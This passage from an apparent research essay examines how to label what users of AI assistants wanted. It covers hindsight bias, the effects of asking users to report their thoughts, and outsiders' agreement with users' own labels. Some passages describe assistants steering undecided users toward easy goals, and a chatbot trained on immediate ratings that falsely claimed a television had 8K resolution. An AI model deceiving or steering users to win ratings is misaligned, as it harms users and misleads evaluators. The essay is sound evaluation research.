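Machiyama and colleagues note that the usual explanation is that people rationalise what has happened. They add that a woman's preference about an abstract future child may really differ from her emotional reaction to an actual pregnancy. Some women may also have changed their minds before they conceived, in which case the later answer could be correct and the earlier one out of date. The interviews were about a year apart, and 20% of the women who wanted no more children either wanted another or were unsure by the next interview, without having become pregnant. Such changes probably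 explain only part of the mismatch. *On the Stability of Reported Pregnancy Intentions from Pregnancy to 1 Year* cites another study that interviewed more than 1,000 young Malawian women every four months, which left less time for a change of mind, and the later reports still tended to undercount unintended pregnancies.

*Pregnancy intentions by sexual orientation among pregnancies across the life course*, however, found that the longer ago a pregnancy was, the less often people said they had been actively trying for it. If people steadily changed their account of their intentions to fit the child they now had, they should have said this more often about older pregnancies. But the older pregnancies also came from an earlier period, when intentions may have been different.

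Memories of a prediction do not always shift towards the actual outcome either. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026) asked 243 Americans to imagine the 2024 presidential election shortly before it took place and later to recall what they had predicted. Harris voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they had predicted, and Trump voters a fairer one. But Harris voters also remembered being more optimistic than they had been, perhaps because this helped explain their disappointment. A traveller who hates her village might similarly remember having wanted the mountains all along.

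Most of the gaps in these studies are much longer than a chat. A user may remember a goal from half an hour ago far better than a patient remembers a wish from last year. But people in the treatment study misremembered their earlier wishes mainly when those wishes had changed, and evaluators most need labels for users whose goals change during the task. Misremembering an earlier choice may also be associated with changing it. *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* found that people who misremembered which painting they had first chosen were much more likely to reverse that choice later.

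### Reports of reasons

Surveys often ask users what they wanted and why. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what caused their own behaviour, and offer a plausible cause instead. In one of their studies, shoppers picked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

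Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's stocking test was unfair, because each shopper saw one row of stockings and made one choice, while the effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they were attending to, and that errors arise mostly when people are asked about something they never attended to and have to infer the answer. Nisbett and Wilson had already granted that people know their own plans and the focus of their attention better than an observer does.

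Goals are more like plans than hidden causes. If the traveller was thinking about peace and quiet at turn 1, nothing in the stockings study suggests that she can't say so. Her explanation of why she dropped hiking deserves less trust. She may say that she needed a rest when she was actually swayed by how the assistant described the options, with a long list of warnings for the hike and one pleasant paragraph for the coast. The annotators in Wu's choice-blindness experiment gave equally fluent reasons for responses they had not chosen.

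### The May trip in hindsight

At turn 6, the traveller asked for a quiet village on the coast. Suppose she then answers a survey question about what she had wanted at the start by writing, "I wanted a rest all along." Her answer is true if she had the village in mind from the beginning, and false if she wanted to hike and changed her mind. If she hadn't decided, she has described an open goal as a settled one, and she may fully believe her answer.

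An evaluator who uses "rest" as the label for turn 1 can reward an assistant for steering her. Suppose two assistants receive her first message, when she has settled only the month and the budget. One shows her a hiking plan and a museum plan, lets her look into hiking, and then helps her change plans. The other recommends the coast from its first reply, keeps describing how restful it would be, and never mentions hiking or museums. In both cases she ends up in the same village and reports having wanted rest all along.

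If we score both assistants against that report, the first missed her goal at turn 3, when it offered two plans that were not restful, and it wasted several turns on mountains. The second gets credit for matching her goal from the start, although it supplied that goal itself. A model trained on such scores would learn to settle open questions early, in favor of whatever it could most easily deliver.

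When users misremember what they wanted as closer to what the assistant gave them, every assistant scores too high, and the most persuasive one may gain the most. Even a small average effect could change the ranking of two assistants that are otherwise close. A larger sample doesn't remove this error, because it is systematic.

### Checking recall against a log

Evaluators can measure how much users misremember what they wanted with a memory test from psychology. They record what users say they want at turn 1, ask them after the task what they had wanted at turn 1, and compare the two answers. A control group also states a goal and recalls it after the same delay, but sees no plans in between.

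Suppose that each user rates how much rest matters to her from 0 to 100, or ticks "undecided". Among users whose assistants led them to the coast, the average rating in the log is 40 and the average they recall is 70. In the control group, the log also says 40 and people recall 48. The part of the shift that comes from the conversation and its result is then

(70 − 40) − (48 − 40) = 22 points.

The control group is there because people forget and guess even when nothing has happened. Its task must not shift their memories. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge* (Kreis, Pachur and Groß, 2021), 292 people estimated the populations of countries. People who got no feedback showed no hindsight bias, and neither did people who saw the correct numbers but believed they were film budgets. However, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier work in which memories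 also shifted after people learned the values of other objects in the same domain. A control user's memory might therefore shift too if they spend the interval reading about someone else's beach holiday, so an unrelated task would be safer.

The evaluator could also copy Fischhoff's first experiment and have the assistant suggest the coast to some users and the mountains to others, at random. If the two groups gave the same answers at turn 1 but later remember different ones, the assistant's output has changed their memories. Users who tick "undecided" at turn 1 would be the most informative, since any destination they later remember wanting is an error.

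The corrected shift of 22 points estimates how much the assistant's output contributed, but the label is wrong by the full 30, whatever the cause. The treatment study suggests that the part of the shift that occurs without an outcome needn't be small. Both figures are averages, so an evaluator can't correct one traveller's answer by subtracting 22 from it. For any user with a log, the log is the better record of turn 1 anyway. The comparison is useful mainly on a sample of users, to find out whether surveys of everyone else can be trusted. One drawback is that a question at turn 1 may prompt the traveller to decide something she would have left open.

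### Judging the result

People are better able to say whether something turned out well than what they wanted from it, but only once they have seen the outcome. Most ratings of assistants come before then. A traveller who gives five stars at the end of a chat about visiting a village has not yet been there, so she is rating what she expects of the visit.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show what can go wrong when developers train on such ratings. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let θ stand for what the user prefers, s for the state of the world (for example, whether a television really has 8K resolution), and U for the utility the user can expect from acting in that state. Then

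foresight value = the average of U(s; θ), with s drawn from what the user believes after the conversation;

hindsight value = the average of U(s; θ), with s drawn from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user believe something false, such as that a cheap television has 8K resolution. This doesn't work on the hindsight value, because the chatbot's words don't influence the model that supplies the facts.

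Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated marketplace. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution at the lowest possible price, and chooses between three products or buys nothing. Each product has a price and eight features, which the chatbot can see and the customer has to ask about. The utility measure is simple:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product fails to meet the requirement
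- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid

In one example, two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores about 0.77. A third television costs $1,010, and its listing does not give the resolution. The chatbot that learned from immediate feedback told the customer that this television had 8K, and the customer bought it.

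A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. One version of the chatbot learned from comparisons made immediately. The other used reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), so it learned from comparisons made after the customers found out whether the product they had bought met their requirement. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, one such chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 and a utility of −0.71, which means that its customers were very satisfied even though most had bought the wrong product. The version with hindsight had lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but higher utility, at 0.18.

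Liang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios with one of the two kinds of chatbot. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

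| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator relying on the first ratings would have judged the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. The experiment strongly supports asking people again once they know the result. For our traveller, that would mean a second survey in June.

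Hindsight doesn't help with a goal that was still forming. The preferences θ are the same in both formulas, and in the experiment the researchers gave each participant a requirement such as "must have 8K resolution", so hindsight supplied a missing fact about the product. A traveller who reports after her trip that the village was noisy gives the same kind of useful information, because she had settled on "quiet" by turn 6. But if θ contained no destination at turn 1, no fact she later learns about the village can add one to what she wanted then.

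If θ can change during the conversation, an assistant can also earn a good rating by changing what the user wants. Liang and colleagues stop a chatbot from gaining by distorting what the user believes, but they don't need to stop it from changing what she wants, because their customers' wants never change. Suppose an assistant talked the undecided traveller into going to the coast, then found her a pleasant village there. Her five-star rating in June would be honest and well informed. It would be good evidence that the holiday went well, but not that the assistant had understood her first message.

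Even a well-informed judgement covers only what the person got. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 one qualified, and the customer bought it. It did have adjustable racks, so hindsight gave the customer no reason to complain. Similarly, the traveller will never find out about the village twenty kilometres further on that she would have liked better.

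People who judge a decision after the event also tend to give too much credit for good luck and too much blame for bad luck, a tendency called outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 with medical and other decisions. People rated the same decision to operate more favourably when the patient recovered than when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first of the 1988 experiments with 692 participants instead of the original 20, and again found that outcomes affected people's ratings.

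Outcome bias is a separate problem from hindsight bias. The traveller may remember that she asked for a quiet village and still mark the assistant down because it rained for four days. The marketplace largely avoids this because the chatbot could look up whether a television had 8K, whereas nobody could have looked up the weather for a trip in May. An evaluator can average over many travellers who received similar plans, so that good and bad weather roughly cancel out, but a single traveller's rating in June will still depend partly on the rain.

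## Does asking users during the task give better labels?

Asking the traveller at turn 1 what she wants avoids hindsight bias, but it may prompt her to decide something she would have left open. Psychologists call this reactivity, meaning that measuring a person's thinking or behaviour changes it.

The size of the effect depends on what the evaluator asks for. Having people say their thoughts aloud seems to change their thinking little, but having them explain themselves often changes it. Unfortunately, two large recent projects that collected labels from users of AI assistants relied heavily on explanations.

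### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they work on a task. If they fall silent, the researcher says something like "please keep talking", but otherwise doesn't interrupt.

The theory behind the method comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). According to the theory, people can directly report only what they are attending to, which is held in a short-term memory with room for about four items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate result 315, but not how they remembered that 7 times 5 is 35.

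Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speaking:

- At level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. The traveller might mutter "May, six hundred at most" as she types.
- At level 2, they put something else into words, such as a mental picture of an empty beach. This can slow them down but should not change the course of their thinking.
- At level 3, they have to pick out a certain kind of thought, or work out something they were not attending to. If a researcher asks the traveller why she wants to go away in May, she may have to come up with a reason on the spot. This can change what she thinks next.

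The experiments they review mostly fit these predictions. In one from 1973, 40 people thought aloud while they learned to tell pairs of letters apart by features such as size or colour. They solved as many problems as 20 people who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer.

Asking for reasons, by contrast, improved performance. Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith studied the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They asked some players to give a reason for every move, and those players needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version of the puzzle. In a follow-up study, players who stated their reasons only to themselves improved as much as players who said them aloud. The improvement therefore seems to come from looking for a reason, so asking users for reasons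 in a private text box that the assistant never sees could have the same effect.

Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies of this kind in 2011. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reports that they found no reactivity when people only voiced their current thoughts, but better performance when researchers asked for more, such as explanations. The review adds that even plain thinking aloud may affect performance on some tasks.

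These results are less reassuring for labels of intent, because the experimenter set the goal of each puzzle and measured how well people reached it. A holiday has no correct answer, so thinking aloud could change the traveller's choice of destination without making the planning any worse, and a measure of performance would miss that change.

*The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* (Choi and Arguello, 2026) comes closer, because its participants had to decide for themselves what to look for online. The 44 university employees spent half an hour learning about gut bacteria and health while saying their thoughts aloud as they came. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether thinking aloud had influenced them. Three people said it had made them more aware of their goals, and one of the three wrote, "I kept realizing that I didn't have goals in mind." Another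 said it had made them choose a path and stick to it.

The participant without goals had the kind of intent that evaluators struggle to label, and thinking aloud revealed it. But the same participant reported that thinking aloud made them more goal-oriented, so the method seems to have changed the intent it revealed, even though the moderator never asked for reasons. The evidence is weak because it consists of a few people's explanations of their own behaviour, and nobody did the task in silence for comparison.

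For the May trip, a recording of the traveller thinking aloud could distinguish three histories that look identical in the transcript. If she has the village in mind, she may murmur "somewhere by the sea, not too busy" as she types. If she wants to hike, she may wonder aloud whether her boots will last. If she has no destination, she may say "no idea where, I just need to get away".

Her omissions are harder to interpret. People who think aloud report only what they are attending to, and they don't always need to attend to a requirement they have already settled. The vegan looking for a restaurant may type her whole request without thinking about meat, because she has been vegan for ten years. If an evaluator takes her silence to mean she hasn't decided, the label will again be "food: open".

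### Commenting on a replay

People can also work in silence and then comment on a recording of what they did. Van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens compared the two methods in *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols* (2003). They gave 40 students seven searches in a university library's online catalogue, such as finding how many Dutch publications it had on Shakespeare. Half the students thought aloud as they searched, and the other half commented on a video of their searches straight afterwards. *Rethinking Thinking Aloud* (2018) describes a similar experiment on another university library's website, with 60 students in three groups, the third of which used both methods.

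In both experiments, researchers counted how many problems with the site each student revealed. Some problems showed in what the student did, some only in what the student said, and some in both. The table gives averages per student.

| | Van den Haak and colleagues: during | Replay | *Rethinking Thinking Aloud*: during | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 7 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
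| Problems seen in behaviour only | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Problems found in speech only | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Problems found in both | 6.7 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| All problems | 13.9 | 13.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

The two experiments had different results. In the first, students who talked while they worked completed fewer tasks and made more visible mistakes, and their comments added almost nothing to what the researchers could learn from their behaviour. In the second, talking had no significant effect on how many tasks students completed, and the students who talked while working brought up more problems than those who watched a replay.

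The 2018 paper suggests that its groups were better matched. Another possible reason is that the first set of tasks was harder, since students completed fewer than half of them. Someone who is struggling has little attention left for talking, and a user trying to compare two long itineraries may be in a similar position.

Labelling intent from a replay can't influence the task, which is already over, and seeing what was on the screen helps people remember. But van den Haak and colleagues think their replay group mentioned more problems partly because they had time to comment on more of them. A usability researcher can use a complaint that occurs to someone only while watching the video. But the traveller already knows about the village when she watches herself type her first message, and a thought that first occurs to her during the replay is an error in a label for turn 1.

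Having users watch a replay after thinking aloud adds little for the extra time it takes. In the 2018 experiment, the group that did both found 52 different problems, only five of which came from the replay alone. Their sessions took nearly twice as long as those of the group that only thought aloud.

### Thinking aloud at scale

Think-aloud studies used to be small because people had to transcribe and code the recordings by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Software reminded players to talk when they went quiet, and a speech recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the player had tried.

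Two of the researchers coded 50 rounds of the game by hand, which took them an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes. At that pace, all 4,947 usable rounds would have taken 816 hours. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in less than two hours for $74. Its graphs agreed with the researchers' graphs somewhat less than the two researchers' graphs agreed with each other. The model is now old, and a newer one would probably do better.

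The experiment also included 60 people who played in silence. They solved 53% of their problems, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to a round of roughly two minutes. The same problems were hard for both groups, so talking doesn't seem to have changed how people approached the game.

An evaluator could use the same tools to record thousands of people planning holidays. Some recordings would be useless, since Wurgaft and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their rounds because players said nothing relevant. Coding would also be less certain. Software can check whether a player who says "six times four" had a six and a four available, but it can't check whether a traveller who says "somewhere nice" has an open goal or a settled wish, vaguely put.

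### ThoughtTrace

Typing is easier to collect than speech. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online to chat with one of 20 language models, without telling them which. Each person chose two everyday tasks, such as planning or learning something, and had ten minutes for each.

Users could click a button under each message they sent to add their reasons for sending it, and one under each reply to add their reaction. The assistant never saw these notes, which the researchers call thoughts. In one conversation, a user sent a routine-looking request for help preparing for a trip, but in the attached thought expressed the worries of an inexperienced international traveler. The assistant replied with a standard checklist. The user noted privately that it was generic and ignored the conference the trip was for, but the user's next message only asked for a structured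 breakdown.

The preprint, which contains the detailed results, reports 2,155 conversations, 17,058 messages and 10,174 thoughts. Jin and colleagues' conference abstract reports slightly more, with 2,206 conversations and 10,556 thoughts. At least four in ten of the messages counted in the preprint have no thought attached.

Jin and colleagues tested whether three leading models of the time could guess the user's written thoughts from the conversation. A score of 1 meant no meaningful overlap with those thoughts, 3 a partial match that missed the core, and 5 a full match. The models also tried to predict the user's next message, first from the conversation alone and then with the user's thoughts added. These predictions were scored from 0 to 100.

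| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing reasons (1–5) | 2.83 | 3.02 | 2.94 | 2.93 |
| Guessing reactions (1–5) | 2.36 | 2.87 | 2.40 | 2.54 |
| Next message, conversation only (0–100) | 21.4 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 21.6 |
| Next message, with thoughts (0–100) | 27.4 | 28.9 | 35.5 | 30.6 |

The models did worse on reactions than on reasons, although they could usually see what the user had written next. Users seem to keep many of their reactions to themselves. In the same conversations, Jin and colleagues found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in users' thoughts but only 450 in their messages. An evaluator who relies on users to complain in the chat would miss more than half of these cases.

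Language models did all the scoring. The researchers never had a model judge its own guesses, which reduces the risk of a model scoring its own wording too highly. A score of 2.93 still depends on how strictly the judge applies the scale, so comparing the scores for reasons and reactions is more informative than either score alone.

A simpler worry is that the instructions let users add thoughts at any time, even after the ten minutes were up. Someone could write their reaction to the third reply after sending the fourth message, and describe a reaction that fits what they did next. This would make thoughts look better at predicting messages than they are. Each thought has a time stamp, so researchers could rerun the test using only the thoughts that users wrote before sending the next message.

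### Reasons and reactions

ThoughtTrace asks for the riskiest kind of report by Ericsson and Simon's standard, because its questions go beyond what users were already thinking. In a text box under a user's message, it asks for "your reasons for sending this message", and in one under a reply, it asks "where and why" the user is satisfied or dissatisfied. Users are also told in the tutorial that the researchers will evaluate the quality of their thoughts, which gives them a motive to write something better than "no idea yet".

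Jin and colleagues acknowledge that annotation may shape the interaction. They write that users who know they must describe their thoughts may exaggerate their preferences or adopt "cleaner intentions", because definite states of mind are easier to put into words. They treat the notes as records of what users reported thinking, which may differ from what they actually thought.

For most of the tasks this may not matter much. A student who needs a study plan for a medical exam has an obvious reason for asking, and writing it down is unlikely to change it. A goal that is still forming is more likely to change when the user writes it down. Suppose the traveller types "a short trip in May", sees the box for her reasons, and writes "I need a rest", which may be true. She then judges the hiking plan and the museum plan by how restful they seem, and finds both lacking.

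The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler suggested in 1991 that asking people for reasons can lead them to look for the option with the best reasons and lose sight of which is best. For example, when a stranger will grade the explanation, choosing a quiet village may be easier to justify than an odd wish to see a particular museum again.

If that happens, the label can be wrong about turn 1 and still pass every later check. The traveller wrote "rest", then asked for a quiet village and was pleased to get one. Her label predicts her behaviour because writing it influenced what she did next. For the same reason, the rise from 21.6 to 30.6 in predicting the next message doesn't prove that users already had the reasons they gave.

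Jin and colleagues' categories for reasons have a related gap. A language model sorted every reason into one of seven types, including the user's goal, continuing the task, changing direction, and expectations about content or style. None is for a user who has not decided what they want. The model would have had to put a reason like "just seeing what comes up" under one of the seven, so we can't learn from the published totals how common open goals were.

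Reactions are probably the better source of labels when a goal is still forming. If the traveller writes "too many early starts" under the hiking itinerary, she is judging a specific plan, which doesn't require a settled goal. Her note is good evidence of what she wanted at turn 6. Writing it could still influence her, since people may take a complaint more seriously once they have put it into words. The question also invites complaints, while nothing in the chat does, which may explain part of the difference between 1,000 and 450.

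### Pop-up questions in a live chatbot

ThoughtTrace users knew they were in a study and had agreed to annotate. In *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) instead questioned people who were using a commercial chatbot for their own purposes. They call the method author labelling, because the person who wrote a message also labels it.

A small language model checked whether each message was worth asking about. If it was, the user saw a pop-up with four questions that each took one click or one word to answer. Users earned eight cents per answer. In October and November 2025, the system displayed 54,977 pop-ups and collected 185,548 answers.

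The researchers then had outsiders guess how users had answered 1,962 questions about the users' feelings and motives. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Crowd workers were right 33% of the time, while a group of 30 volunteers whom the paper calls experts and three language models were right 42% to 43% of the time.

That comparison assumes the users' answers are correct, so it can't show that they are. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which a model predicted one of a user's answers from five others. With the user's own answers as examples, the best model was right 46.9% of the time. With labels from the experts, language models or crowd workers instead, it was right between 40.8% and 43.6% of the time. But the answer it had to predict also came from the user, so the test shows only that people are fairly consistent.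 That is a kind of reliability, but consistent answers can still be wrong, as they would be if someone clicked "just curious" every time regardless of their intent.

The questions are often leading. One user asked whether there were any indoor pools heated to 96 degrees near Panama City, Florida. The pop-up read, "What's driving your need for a 96-degree pool in Panama City?" and listed relaxation, stress relief, curiosity and comfort as answers, but the user may have had a medical reason, such as a bad back.

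Ericsson and Simon warned in 1980 that when researchers offer a fixed set of answers that doesn't fit how someone is thinking, the person has to infer which one is closest, and researchers can't tell from the reply that this has happened. They considered an unprompted remark the strongest evidence of what someone had in mind, and a "yes" to a specific suggestion the weakest. In the author labelling system, one of the answers on offer was also the system's own prediction, so a user who hadn't thought about the matter could agree with it.

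The authors also had a commercial interest in the method. Ma, Johnson and a third author, Nolan Bridges, belong to Echo Group, the company that runs the chatbot and uses it to recommend products. They used the answers to train the company's advertising system. Users clicked on 7.5% of the resulting advertisements, compared with 1.4% for an outside company's banners, which ran for part of the same period.

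This is a large difference, but the labels may not explain all of it, because Echo Group's advertisements were also written to fit the conversation. Clicks are poor evidence that a label captured what the user wanted before being asked. A person who asks how to make a blanket, and then has to say whether it is a gift, may start thinking about gifts.

### When users say they are not sure

Ma and colleagues argue that an outside annotator usually answers "not sure" because the message doesn't contain enough information, but that when the person who wrote the message gives the same answer, there may be no correct label to find. This distinction matters for goals that are still forming, but they don't test it, and the sample questions in the paper don't offer a plain "not sure" option.

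Suppose 100 travellers all type "a short trip in May, 600 euros", and 30 of them have not chosen a destination. An outsider who reads the message has to answer "not sure" for all 100, since the words are the same. That answer gives no information about which travellers are undecided, so the chance that any one of them is undecided is still 30%.

Now suppose the travellers answer for themselves. Of the 30 who are undecided, 80% tick "not sure", which makes 24 people. Of the 70 who have decided, 10% tick it too, perhaps because they are in a hurry, which makes 7. The chance that someone who ticks "not sure" is really undecided is then

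24 / (24 + 7) ≈ 77%.

Of the 69 people who tick something else, only 6 (about 9%) are undecided. The result depends on how honestly people use the option. If the pop-up pays eight cents for any answer, many more of the decided travellers may tick whatever is quickest.

A traveller who answers "not sure" may not have decided, may not understand the question, or may want something that isn't on the list. An evaluator can separate these by offering "I haven't decided yet" and "none of these" as different answers. Asking about the budget and the destination separately also helps. Asking "have you decided where to go?" before showing any destinations makes it easy for her to say no and avoids suggesting a beach to someone who hadn't thought of one.

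Even that question may start her thinking about where to go. An evaluator can test whether it changes users' choices by asking a random half of them and comparing the destinations the two groups choose. If 38% of the users who were asked choose the coast, compared with 50% of those who weren't, the question changed the destination of at least 12 people in every 100. If the shares are equal, the question may still have pushed some people towards the coast and as many away from it.

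## Can outside annotators tell what a user wanted?

An annotator who reads the transcript after the traveller has left can't influence where she goes, so third-party annotation avoids the problem with pop-up questions. It is also cheap enough that an evaluator can have several people, or several language models, label the same conversation. If the labels mostly agree, the evaluator usually reports this as a sign of quality.

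Agreement between outside annotators shows only that their labels are reliable. To find out whether the labels are valid, researchers have to compare them with what users say they wanted. Few have done this, and most of them found a large gap between the two.

### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will agree on some labels by luck, especially if there are only two labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

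kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.4 or more counts as moderate and 0.6 or more as substantial.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 opening messages into "goal settled" and "goal open", and the users who wrote the messages do the same. Everyone uses each label half the time. Two people labelling at random would both say "settled" for 25% of the messages and both say "open" for another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. The annotators agree with each other on 90 messages, which gives

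(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8.

Each annotator agrees with the user on 60 messages, which gives

(0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2.

These labels are reliable but mostly not valid. This could happen if both annotators treat a short message as a sign of an open goal. They would then both mark "a short trip in May, 600 euros" as open, even if the traveller already had a particular village in mind.

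Discarding the messages the annotators disagree on would hardly help. Given these figures, both annotators must be right about 55 messages, both wrong about 35, and split on the other 10. Of the 90 remaining labels, only 55, or 61%, match the user's.

### Searchers and outsiders

Web search researchers have compared outsiders with users directly. Sappelli and colleagues recruited 11 academics and PhD students and logged their Google searches with a browser plugin. The participants periodically labelled searches from the past 48 hours. They described 605 queries on seven dimensions, including the topic, the kind of result they wanted (text, images, video or a map), and how much the time or place mattered.

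*Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013) reported how well outsiders labelled the same queries using the same form. Four of the researchers served as the outsiders, and at least two of them labelled each query. The table gives the average kappa between two outsiders and between an outsider and the searcher.

| Dimension | Outsider and outsider | Outsider and searcher |
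|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Type of action (find information, do something, reach a known site) | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Kind of result | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Importance of a trustworthy source | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Importance of time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Importance of place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Specificity | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Outside annotators reached moderate agreement with each other on four dimensions, but with the searchers on only two, topic and place. They often agreed with each other about whether a query was time-sensitive, but seldom with the person who had typed it. The wording rarely helped, since only 2 of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive contained a word related to time. None of the 33 queries from people who wanted images, such as "photosynthesis", contained a word like "image" or "picture".

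Of the seven, specificity comes closest to distinguishing a settled goal from an open one, because it measures whether the searcher wanted one particular fact or general information. Outside annotators barely did better than chance at judging it. If they assumed that short queries were vague, they would often have been wrong. Searchers reported a highly specific goal for 331 queries, and 187 of those were only one or two words long.

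Kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, which explains some of the low numbers. Searchers marked 546 of the 605 queries as looking for information. If two people each use a label 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of the queries by chance, so even 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. But this affects both columns in roughly the same way, so it doesn't explain why the second is so much lower than the first.

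The searchers' own labels may also be wrong. They labelled up to two days after searching, when they had already seen the results, so hindsight may have biased their labels. Careless labelling by searchers would also lower the second column. The table therefore shows how far outsiders' labels are from what searchers later reported, which may differ from what the searchers wanted when they typed.

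Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach ran into this problem on a larger scale in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012). Crowd workers sorted 49,919 queries from a German search portal, with two workers for each query. They could mark a query as an attempt to reach a particular website, carry out a transaction such as a download, buy something, or find something local. The researchers then put a survey link on the results pages for the same queries, and 549 people answered questions about the search they had just made.

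Workers and searchers gave identical labels for only 11% of the queries. Searchers said they wanted a particular website for 35% of queries, while at least one worker thought they did for 80%. Agreement was highest for local searches, at 85%. But so few searches were local that two people guessing independently at about the observed rates would agree on 85% to 90% of all searches. If the 85% includes the queries that neither side marked as local, the workers may have been no better than chance at recognizing local searches.

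Lewandowski and colleagues also found the searchers' own answers unsatisfactory. Only 260 of the 549 passed a plausibility check. In a typical failure, a person typed a web address such as "Facebook.com" but did not say that they were looking for a specific website. The researchers thought that many people had misunderstood the questions. They also suggested that some searchers may not know what they want when they start, and hope that the search engine will give them ideas.

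Some of the odd answers would then be signs of still-forming intent, though probably not those about Facebook. The check can't separate these answers from the rest, because the researchers judged what a searcher could plausibly have meant from the words of the query. Discarding the implausible answers increased agreement between searchers and crowd workers, as expected, since the discarded answers were the ones outsiders found hard to believe.

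In the same survey, 75 queries came up more than once, and people who typed the same query usually reported different intents. An annotator who sees only the query can't be right about all of them. Conversations with an assistant contain much more text than a search query, which should help, but the outsiders in the author-labelling study and the models in ThoughtTrace still often guessed wrong.

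### Emotions in social media posts

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also compares outsiders with writers, but it uses longer texts and asks about emotions rather than goals. The researchers had 123 people upload 729 of their own social media posts and tick the emotions each one expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

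The researchers compared each group's majority label with the author's. Precision is the share of the emotions ticked by the group that the author also ticked, and recall is the share of the author's emotions that the group also ticked. The F1 score combines the two into a number between 0 and 1, and macro F1 averages that score over all the emotions, giving each equal weight.

| | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
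|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than people because they found more of the authors' emotions, though their precision was no higher. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher. But they can't recover what the author left out. One author wrote, "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", and ticked love, excitement and optimism. A reader might guess love or excitement, but would need to know more about the author or the dove to guess optimism.

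The models also generally agreed with each other more than the human annotators did. Replacing a panel of people with a panel of models could raise agreement much more than validity, because models that learned from similar text may share the same assumptions about what people usually mean.

Emotion is only a stand-in for intent here. A request may be easier to read than a post about a dove, because people who want something have a reason to say what it is. Li and colleagues found that outsiders did best when writers used explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you". By the same logic, any annotator will get the traveller's budget right, because she typed "600 euros". But an evaluator needs labels for the parts she didn't write down, which are harder to judge.

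Li and colleagues kept writers' own labels even when some looked spurious, because an outsider can't verify what somebody else felt. In *Understanding Annotator Perception*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) found that third-person labels often fail to match what writers report about their own psychological states.

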